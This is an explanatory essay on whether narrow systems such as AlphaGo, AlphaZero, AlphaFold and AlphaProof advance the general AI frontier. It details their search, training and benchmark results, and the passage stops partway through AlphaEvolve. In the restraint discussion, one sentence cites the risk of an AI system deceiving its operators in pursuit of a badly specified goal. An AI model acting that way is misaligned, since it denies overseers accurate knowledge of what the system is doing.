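# Do narrow superhuman systems such as AlphaFold and AlphaProof advance the AI frontier?

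## What would it mean for a system that does one thing to advance the AI frontier?

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began work on it in 2018. In 2020, the second version dominated the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a blind test in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. John Moult, who co-founded the test, said then that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem (Randolph, 2026, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*). But AlphaFold cannot write a sentence, play chess, add numbers or explain what a protein is.

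It is hard to settle whether a narrow system like AlphaFold advances the AI frontier. AlphaFold predicted protein structures more accurately than any earlier program, but its 2020 CASP results did not immediately make the best general-purpose AI more capable.

Three other systems from the same laboratory raise the same difficulty. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2024, AlphaProof wrote computer-checkable proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and, together with a geometry program, reached the silver-medal standard. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, looks for better algorithms by having language models write and rewrite code. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, traces the later systems back to AlphaGo, but his *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) calls the laboratory's scientific models "highly specialized".

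All four use neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, with an adjustable number called a weight on each connection. Programmers train a network instead of writing its rules. They show it examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and let an algorithm adjust the weights to reduce the error. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it learns grammar, facts and some reasoning in the process.

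Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The system tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning games. A language model can be rewarded when an automatic check confirms that a calculation is correct or that a program runs. Developers use this method to improve models at tasks such as mathematics and coding, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

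Developers measure training computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 with 26 zeros) in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a digest of the same report on the law blog Inside Privacy. Larger runs account for most of the past decade's progress. More recently, developers have also gained a good deal by letting models compute for longer on each question.

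### Narrow and general

A narrow system performs well in one domain but is no use for most other tasks. A general model, today usually a large language model, can take on a wide range of tasks without being rebuilt. The general frontier is the level of ability of the best general models at a given date.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid to score AI systems separately on performance (depth) and generality (breadth). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks.) Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task. At all but the lowest performance level, those people are adults with the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

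| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | none |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
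| Superhuman: better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold at the Superhuman level because it does its one task better than the world's leading scientists. They place AlphaGo one level lower, although it beat a champion, and its successor AlphaZero at the Superhuman level. They call these placements approximate, so the one-level difference is a weak basis for conclusions.

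In the general column, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks to be rated Competent, and being superhuman at a few of them does not raise its rating. A language model that gained AlphaFold's skill would therefore keep the same rating.

The general column is badly out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the results of recent AI runs a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The treatment of narrow systems has changed much less. That paper reserves "superintelligence" for systems with superhuman ability across virtually all domains, and explicitly excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires breadth as well as depth.

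The definition that Genewein and colleagues use is based on a formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. A system that is perfect at protein tasks but fails at everything else would score close to zero on this measure.

Morris and colleagues do not say exactly where narrow systems end and general ones begin. They leave open which tasks make up the test of generality and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but below 100%. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required at certain levels.

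These gaps affect which systems count as general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind or designing certain peptides. It also lists AlphaEvolve as general-purpose, under the heading of AI agents.

A scale with more steps handles such cases better than two columns do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality on five levels above zero. They put AlphaGo at level one (a single speciality), Waymo's self-driving cars at level two (a family of closely related tasks), and the chatbots ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level three. AlphaFold 3's extra uses all concern biological molecules, which would put it at roughly level two. That makes it broader than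 AlphaGo but much narrower than a system that can both draft a contract and debug a program.

Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence, the usual model for "general", is itself specialised. Evolution fitted people to the tasks they needed to survive, and people mistake those tasks for the full range because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he is weak compared with a modern chess program, and on this view people call him good only because other people are worse.

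They also argue that a system that uses all its computation on one task should outperform one that spreads the same amount over many, and that training on unrelated tasks together can make performance on each of them worse. AlphaFold is their main example of the benefits of specializing. In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence": the capacity to learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do at all. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

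Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected that the argument confuses general with universal intelligence. They call a brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. The two sides seem to be talking about different things, brains with unlimited resources and brains as they are.

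On either view, AlphaFold is still far less general than a language model. It can't go on to learn a new field the way a person who has learned chess can go on to learn law, so it would do as badly on a test of how fast it learns new skills as on Legg and Hutter's average. The argument is stronger as a claim about where progress will come from. If the most capable AI turns out to be a set of specialist systems that engineers have joined together, a protein specialist would be one of the parts, and it would be a mistake to treat it as separate from the main line of progress.

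### Three meanings of "advances the frontier"

The grid shows where systems stand at one point in time, so it includes AlphaFold but doesn't show whether AlphaFold led to any progress in the general column. Someone who says that AlphaFold advanced the frontier could mean that it was the best system in some domain (a narrow lead), that work on it made general models better (spillover), or that it became a tool for general models to use. Ability has many dimensions, and a frontier across them can be defined in several ways, but these three claims need different evidence under any definition.

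AlphaFold led its narrow field in 2020, though other systems have since challenged that lead. In May 2026 the biomedical institute Biohub released ESMFold2, which it says outperforms AlphaFold 3 (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). At the latest CASP, in Rome, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their candidate structures (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). These later systems don't change the fact that AlphaFold led in 2020, so if leading a narrow field is enough, AlphaFold advanced the frontier.

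It is doubtful that AlphaFold's techniques have contributed to general AI models. Hassabis writes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general model, use techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that AlphaProof helped lay the foundation for the company's most capable general models. For AlphaFold, he cites a Nobel Prize and more than three million researchers who use its database, but no technique that passed from it to Gemini. An omission from a company's anniversary essay is weak evidence, but Hassabis is well placed to know of any such technique and has good reason to mention it. The influence of language models on protein models is easier to find. ESMFold2, for example, is built on a "protein language" model, which learns from billions of protein sequences much as a language model learns from text.

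People who worked on AlphaFold may have brought what they learned to general models. Google DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team, and some members moved to other projects inside Google. John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold 2, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic, which builds general models. It is hard to say how much these moves added, because some of these researchers might have gone into general AI years earlier if AlphaFold had never existed. In that case, the project slowed progress on general models a little.

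The clearest support for the tool claim comes from Hassabis, who expects the next generation of AI systems to call on specialised tools. His example is a model that uses AlphaFold when it needs a protein's structure. How much this adds to the general frontier depends on how one scores a model that has tools. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings private and the parts may not be separable. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if using a calculator made a person more intelligent.

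Burnell and colleagues also want the human comparison group to work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same access to external tools. Under that rule, much of a language model's apparent gain from using AlphaFold would disappear. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gives anyone free access to more than 260 million predicted structures, and a biologist can look one up about as easily as a language model can. The model can do more than before, but it hasn't gained on a person who has the same tool. This conclusion would change if AlphaFold were secret and only one company's model could call it.

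The choice of meaning matters most to organisations that have promised not to push the general frontier. Such a promise is a restraint criterion, a rule about which AI development an organisation or state will hold back from. If a narrow lead breaks the promise, the organisation cannot build the world's best protein predictor. It may build one if only spillover into general models counts, but somebody then has to check for that spillover.

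*Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal to stop short of AGI and superintelligence, separates narrow from general-purpose AI and leaves room for capable narrow tools. Morris and colleagues give a reason for drawing the line by generality. They expect the most extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, to appear mainly at the top two levels of general AI. They think the risks of narrow systems are more likely to come from how people use them. That reasoning supports leniency towards a lead in a narrow domain only if the promise was about losing control of AI. If the promise was also about misuse, what the narrow system does would matter too, and a very good model of proteins might deserve more scrutiny than a very good Go player.

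## How do AlphaGo and AlphaFold beat everyone in a single domain?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. Chess programs long handled it by looking several moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with formulas that human experts helped write. Nobody found formulas that worked for Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. Go programs had to learn from examples or from play how to judge positions.

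### AlphaGo

AlphaGo uses neural networks to shrink the search in two ways. A policy network suggests which moves are worth considering, so the program can ignore most of the 250. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow each line of play to the end.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training AlphaGo's policy network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another research group.

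The policy network had learned to imitate experts rather than to win, so the team trained a copy of it by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself (self-play). The trained copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead at all, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

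The value network was harder to train. When trained on complete human games, it memorised their outcomes, because consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. Its error was about twice as large on new games as on the training games (0.37 against 0.19). The team then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game, which almost eliminated the gap (0.234 against 0.226).

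During a match, AlphaGo combines the networks through Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible moves by running many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. AlphaGo scores that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing the game to the end using a much cruder move predictor. It then uses the score to update the running average for every move on the path.

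At each step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average score of the simulations that included the move, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). P is the probability that the policy network gave the move. N is the number of simulations that included the move, N_total is the sum of N over all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that have a high P but have rarely been simulated, and shrinks as N grows.

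Take an invented position with only three legal moves, 100 simulations so far, and c set to 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.55 | 0.60 × 10 / 80 = 0.075 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.30 × 10 / 20 = 0.150 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.533 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average. If it returns a poor score of −0.3, B's average falls to 0.46 and its total to about 0.60, so the following simulation goes to A. When the time for the move is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, which here is A. It uses the count rather than the average because two or three lucky simulations can be enough to produce a high average.

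The search worked better with the original policy network, which imitated humans, than with the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues presume this is because human experts pick a wider range of promising moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in Seoul. Hassabis recalls that commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but that the stone proved decisive about a hundred moves later.

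### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind spent the next few years removing parts of AlphaGo, starting with the human games it had learned from. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which starts from random play and is given only the rules and the positions of the stones. It replaces the separate policy and value networks with a single network and drops the quick play-outs.

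AlphaGo Zero learns by imitating its own search. In the example above, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but the search spent its simulations on them in the proportions 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02. Those proportions are usually a better guide to good play than the network's first guess, so training pushes the network towards them. For each position, training reduces the error

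(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, π is the search's proportion for each move and p is the network's probability for it. (A further small term discourages very large weights.) A better network then makes the next search better, which gives the network something better to imitate.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while the older version had used 48. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human professionals' moves better but lost to the self-taught one, so learning from human examples had apparently limited the program's strength.

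The search matters as much as the network. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points. It is a form of test-time compute, which is computation done while solving a problem rather than during training.

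AlphaGo Zero still contained some design choices that suited only Go. For example, rotating or mirroring a Go board gives an equivalent position, so the program could get eight training positions out of one. This doesn't work in chess, because pawns move in only one direction. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed such features, allowed for draws, and ran the resulting algorithm, AlphaZero, on Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random noise that encourages exploration.

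In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In chess, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 80,000. The two programs ran on quite different hardware, so their match did not isolate the effect of the algorithms. AlphaZero reportedly overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's chips generating its practice games.

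AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows from each move. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, searches without them. It learns a model of the game that predicts the rewards, good moves and likely outcome that follow from a sequence of actions, and it runs the tree search inside that model. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games. Its training still depended on playing the real games, which enforced the rules and reported the results.

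### A general algorithm that makes narrow players

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm but not of any network it has produced. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights. They also encoded the moves differently for each game, so the chess network's output cannot represent a Go move. To get a shogi player, someone has to set up the inputs and outputs for shogi and repeat the whole training run.

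That makes AlphaZero's chess player as narrow as Stockfish, and Morris and colleagues were right to list AlphaZero among the narrow systems. The algorithm is also limited to two-player games with fixed rules and no hidden information, which excludes poker and most of ordinary life.

"AlphaZero" can refer to a trained network or to the algorithm that trained it, and the difference matters when judging whether a narrow project advances the frontier. The trained chess network can only play chess, but the algorithm is a published method that other people can study, change and apply to problems its inventors did not have in mind.

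### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is narrow in a stricter sense, because its designers built facts about proteins into the network itself. It takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, or residues, and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how it does this.

AlphaFold begins by searching large databases for related proteins, usually from other species, and lines up their sequences in a table with one row per protein and one column per residue position. This alignment contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. If columns 12 and 87 change together across hundreds of species, residues 12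 and 87 are probably close to each other in the folded protein, even though they are far apart along the chain. AlphaFold can also use the structure of a related protein if laboratories have already measured it.

The network also keeps a second table that holds its current estimate of how each pair of residues is related in space. Both tables pass through 48 blocks of layers, which use attention, a mechanism also used in language models, to calculate how much each entry should draw on each of the others. In every block, the alignment updates the pair table, and the pair table influences how the network processes the alignment. An estimate that two residues are close can therefore change which evolutionary patterns the network uses next.

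Some of these layers work on triangles of residues. If residue A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 5 from C, then A cannot be more than 10 from C. A table of separately guessed distances could easily break this rule, and then no three-dimensional shape would fit it. AlphaFold updates each pair using the two other sides of the triangles it belongs to, which pushes the table towards distances that can all hold at once.

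The structure module then turns the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid object with a position and an orientation, and starts with all of them at the same point. Over several rounds it moves and rotates them into place. The design deliberately lets the chain break during this process, so that the network can correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. The network also estimates how reliable its prediction is for each residue.

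AlphaFold then feeds its output back in as input and reruns the whole network three times. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling and report that it markedly improves accuracy with little extra training time. They also extracted the intermediate structures to see what the network was doing. It found the right shape for one bacterial transport protein within a few layers, but rearranged the pieces of a difficult protein from the COVID-19 virus many times before settling on a structure.

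The team trained the network on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. That gave high accuracy, but they improved it further by adding some of AlphaFold's own predictions to the training data. A first version predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences. The team kept the most confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures. They cropped the proteins and left out some of the related sequences to prevent the new network from just reproducing the first one's predictions.

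At CASP14, the 2020 round of the blind test, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2's typical error was less than the width of one atom, while the next best method's was about the width of two. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 on the competition's summed score and the runner-up, a group called BAKER, got 92.1.

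AlphaFold 2 was substantially less accurate when it could find fewer than about 30 related sequences. It was also much worse at proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein.

### AlphaFold 3 and its rivals in 2026

Few proteins work alone, and most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, can predict the joint structure of a whole complex of proteins, DNA, RNA and such small molecules (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaFold*). It relies less on the alignment than its predecessor and replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The diffusion model starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the randomness step by step until a structure is left.

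The contest has since moved to complexes, because predictions for simple proteins have little room left to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one entrant got the overall fold right for every target at CASP16 in 2024.

Which predictor is strongest in 2026 depends on the task. For proteins in general, the Chinese system EnsembleFold has the best claim. Mao and Yang report that it had the highest overall score at the latest CASP for single proteins and for complexes, including those of the immune system. Their information comes from one of the two institutions that built EnsembleFold, but CASP is a blind test, so its results are harder to inflate than those of a company's own benchmark. Because EnsembleFold combines several engines, its win provides little evidence about which single model is best.

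For drug design, the strongest candidate is probably IsoDDE, from Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs. According to the company's own figures in *The Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine unlocks a new frontier beyond AlphaFold* (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases of small molecules binding to proteins, those least like the training data. It also produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions on a difficult set of antibodies and their targets.

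Some open models have also outperformed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports tests by Tamarind Bio, which was sceptical when it began them. On one benchmark, OpenDDE had a success rate of 76.1% and ESMFold2 71.1%, against a published 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. The margins were much smaller on a stricter benchmark, built to keep recent structures out of the training data. There, a version of OpenDDE made for antibodies scored 68.2%, ESMFold2 65.5% and AlphaFold 3 60.9%. Tamarind sells access to these models, but it also reports that another model it sells, Protenix-v2, did worse than AlphaFold 3 on the stricter benchmark.

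The newest challenger is Tetra-1, a language model from the start-up SimpleX that works with text and protein structures in one chain of reasoning. *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？*, from the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026), reports that Tetra-1 beat both AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE in tests on unfamiliar structures and complexes. A good result at the next CASP would make that claim much more convincing.

### What each lead rested on

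In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says that when Google DeepMind chooses problems, he looks for a vast space of possible answers, a clear objective, and either enough data to learn from or a simulator that can generate more. Go and protein folding both have a vast space, with about 10^170 board positions in Go and roughly 10^300 possible shapes for an average protein. Their training data came from different sources.

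Using only the rules of Go, a computer can play as many games as the available compute allows and determine the winner of each without error. The scoring rule is a verifier, an automatic check on whether an answer is right, and it takes almost no compute to run. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn from 4.9 million games in three days without a human looking at any of them.

Proteins have no such check. Simulating the physics of folding takes too much computation even for medium-sized proteins, and measuring one structure in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold therefore needed structures that other people had already determined. Hassabis says that about 150,000 were known, collected over thirty to forty years, and that this was "just about enough". Rothman (2023) also stresses in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold was built on decades of experimental work.

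But the archive was public, and the other teams at CASP14 could train on it too. The data made an accurate predictor possible, but the design of the network better explains why AlphaFold won. When Jumper and colleagues removed parts of AlphaFold to see what each one contributed, they found that its accuracy came from many different mechanisms rather than one.

Hassabis presents AlphaFold as a continuation of AlphaGo, and writes that the laboratory later applied AlphaGo's "groundbreaking approach" to many other areas of science. That description fits AlphaFold only loosely, because AlphaFold 2 has no self-play, tree search or reward for winning. It learns from examples with known answers, as AlphaGo's first policy network did, a method that AlphaGo Zero dropped.

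Training AlphaFold on its own predictions is a little like self-play, but the only filter on those predictions is the model's own confidence, so a confident mistake can end up in the training data. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the rules of Go determine who won. The lack of an outside check probably limits how far AlphaFold's method could go without real structures mixed in, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks on only its own games.

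The two projects do share a general idea, which Hassabis describes in the interview with Manyika. A network learns what plausible answers look like, so the program has to consider only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The projects also share people, including David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo papers and a co-author of the AlphaFold 2 paper. But most of the specific techniques in AlphaFold came from elsewhere. Jumper and colleagues trace its self-training to a method called noisy student. They also trained the network to fill in hidden parts of the alignment, an exercise they took from BERT, an early language model.

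## Are AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve narrow if a general model does part of the work?

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 did not use a general model. AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve both depend on Gemini, so it is less clear whether their results count as leads for narrow AI or achievements of general AI. The answer differs between the two because Gemini does a different job in each.

### AlphaProof turns proving into a game

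In Lean, a user begins with a goal, the statement to prove, and applies commands called tactics, which change what remains to be proved. Suppose the goal is to prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n from 0 up. The induction tactic replaces this with two smaller goals. One is to prove the statement for n = 0, and the other is to prove that if it holds for any n, it also holds for n + 1. The proof is finished when no goals remain and Lean's core program, the kernel, has confirmed the whole argument.

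Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaZero's algorithm to this process in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The board position becomes the current list of assumptions and goals, and a move becomes a tactic, which the network writes as text. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a proof of 12 tactics scores −12 and a shorter proof scores better. If a tactic splits the goal into independent parts, only the longest branch counts. For example, if the case n = 0 takes two tactics and the induction step takes nine, the score from that point is −9 rather than −11. This rewards splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

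AlphaProof's network is a transformer, like most language models, and has 3 billion weights. The team first trained it on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of computer code and mathematics, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. Reinforcement learning came last and did most to make it a strong prover. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, it has two outputs: tactics worth trying, and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs.

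These outputs guide a tree search that uses nearly the same formula as AlphaGo's, with an average score Q plus an exploration bonus. Here

Q = γ^(T − 1)

where T is the estimated number of tactics left and γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a goal three tactics from completion would score 0.81 and one ten tactics away would score 0.39.

Two features of proofs required changes to the search. First, a tactic can be almost any string of text, whereas Go allows a limited set of moves. AlphaProof therefore samples a few tactics from the network, discards those that Lean rejects, and samples more at positions that the search visits often. Second, a goal can split into parts that all need proofs. At an ordinary position one successful tactic is enough, so the search favours the most promising one. After a split, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q and works on the part that looks hardest, because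 proving the easy part first would be wasted effort if the hard part turned out to be impossible. Computer scientists call a search with both kinds of position an AND–OR search.

### Gemini supplies the problems

AlphaGo Zero could generate all its training positions by playing from an empty board, but a prover needs many different statements to start from, and people have written very few in Lean. To get more, Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal ones, partly by translating each problem many times.

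Experts translated the first 2,500 or so problems by hand to give Gemini examples. Later, a low-compute version of AlphaProof helped improve Gemini's translations by trying to prove that they were equivalent to the experts' translations of the same problems. The ones it proved equivalent were added to Gemini's training data. Before the 2024 Olympiad, Gemini correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on its first attempt, but only a third of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

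The errors did little harm here, though a rate that high would ruin most training data. A mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and Lean can check any proof or disproof of it. During training, AlphaProof received a random instruction to prove or disprove each statement, and the network learned only from attempts that Lean had verified.

The translation used about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), while the main reinforcement learning run used about 80,000. More computation therefore went into making the problems than into learning to solve them, even without counting the computation used to train Gemini.

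### Training on variants of one problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further through test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, using 791 example pairs of problems and variants. It then generates more variants from the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of related statements. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these and the original problem until it finds a proof or runs out of compute.

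Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof at four compute budgets on three sets of problems that experts had written in Lean. miniF2F covers high-school competitions, formal-imo contains 258 non-geometry problems from past Olympiads, and the PutnamBench test set has 189 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

| Average compute per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench |
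|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best earlier prover in the AlphaProof paper's comparison, scored 88.9% on miniF2F and 5.3% on PutnamBench. Its miniF2F score comes from a different version of the test, so PutnamBench is better evidence of AlphaProof's lead. AlphaProof solved about five times as large a share of the PutnamBench problems, even with only two minutes on one chip per problem.

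The last gains took about 129,000 TPU-days (500 for each of the 258 Olympiad problems), more than the main reinforcement learning run. Even after these gains, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra.

### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two in algebra (problems 1 and 6) and one in number theory (problem 2). It did not solve the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Problem 6 was the hardest that year, and only five contestants solved it. Each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days of test-time training, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

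Problem 4 was in geometry, which AlphaProof could not attempt because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed to state such problems. Google DeepMind instead used AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system in which a language model suggests points and lines to add to the diagram and a symbolic engine uses fixed rules to deduce what follows. For problem 4, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles, and it produced a proof 19 seconds after receiving the formal statement. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 could already solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first AlphaGeometry.

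The two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs under the competition's rules and gave each proof full marks.

People and Gemini both helped AlphaProof. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and problem 5 took them more than a day. Their help probably mattered less than it seems, because in a side experiment the automatic translator produced correct versions of problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved.

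At the contest, AlphaProof needed Gemini, or a person, to guess the answers to those three problems. Each asks for an unknown answer, such as all the numbers with a certain property, and AlphaProof can only prove or disprove a definite statement. The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers per problem, and the right one was always among them. In searches of ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

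### AlphaEvolve puts Gemini in a loop

In AlphaEvolve, Gemini does the creative work itself. The user supplies a description of the problem, a working program that may be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and gives it one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that then runs without the user:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to improve, along with some others to serve as inspiration.
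2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and instructions for proposing changes.
3. Gemini replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and the code to replace it with.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, often on easy tests first so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the better programs become the starting points for later rounds.

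The original version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer, better ones.

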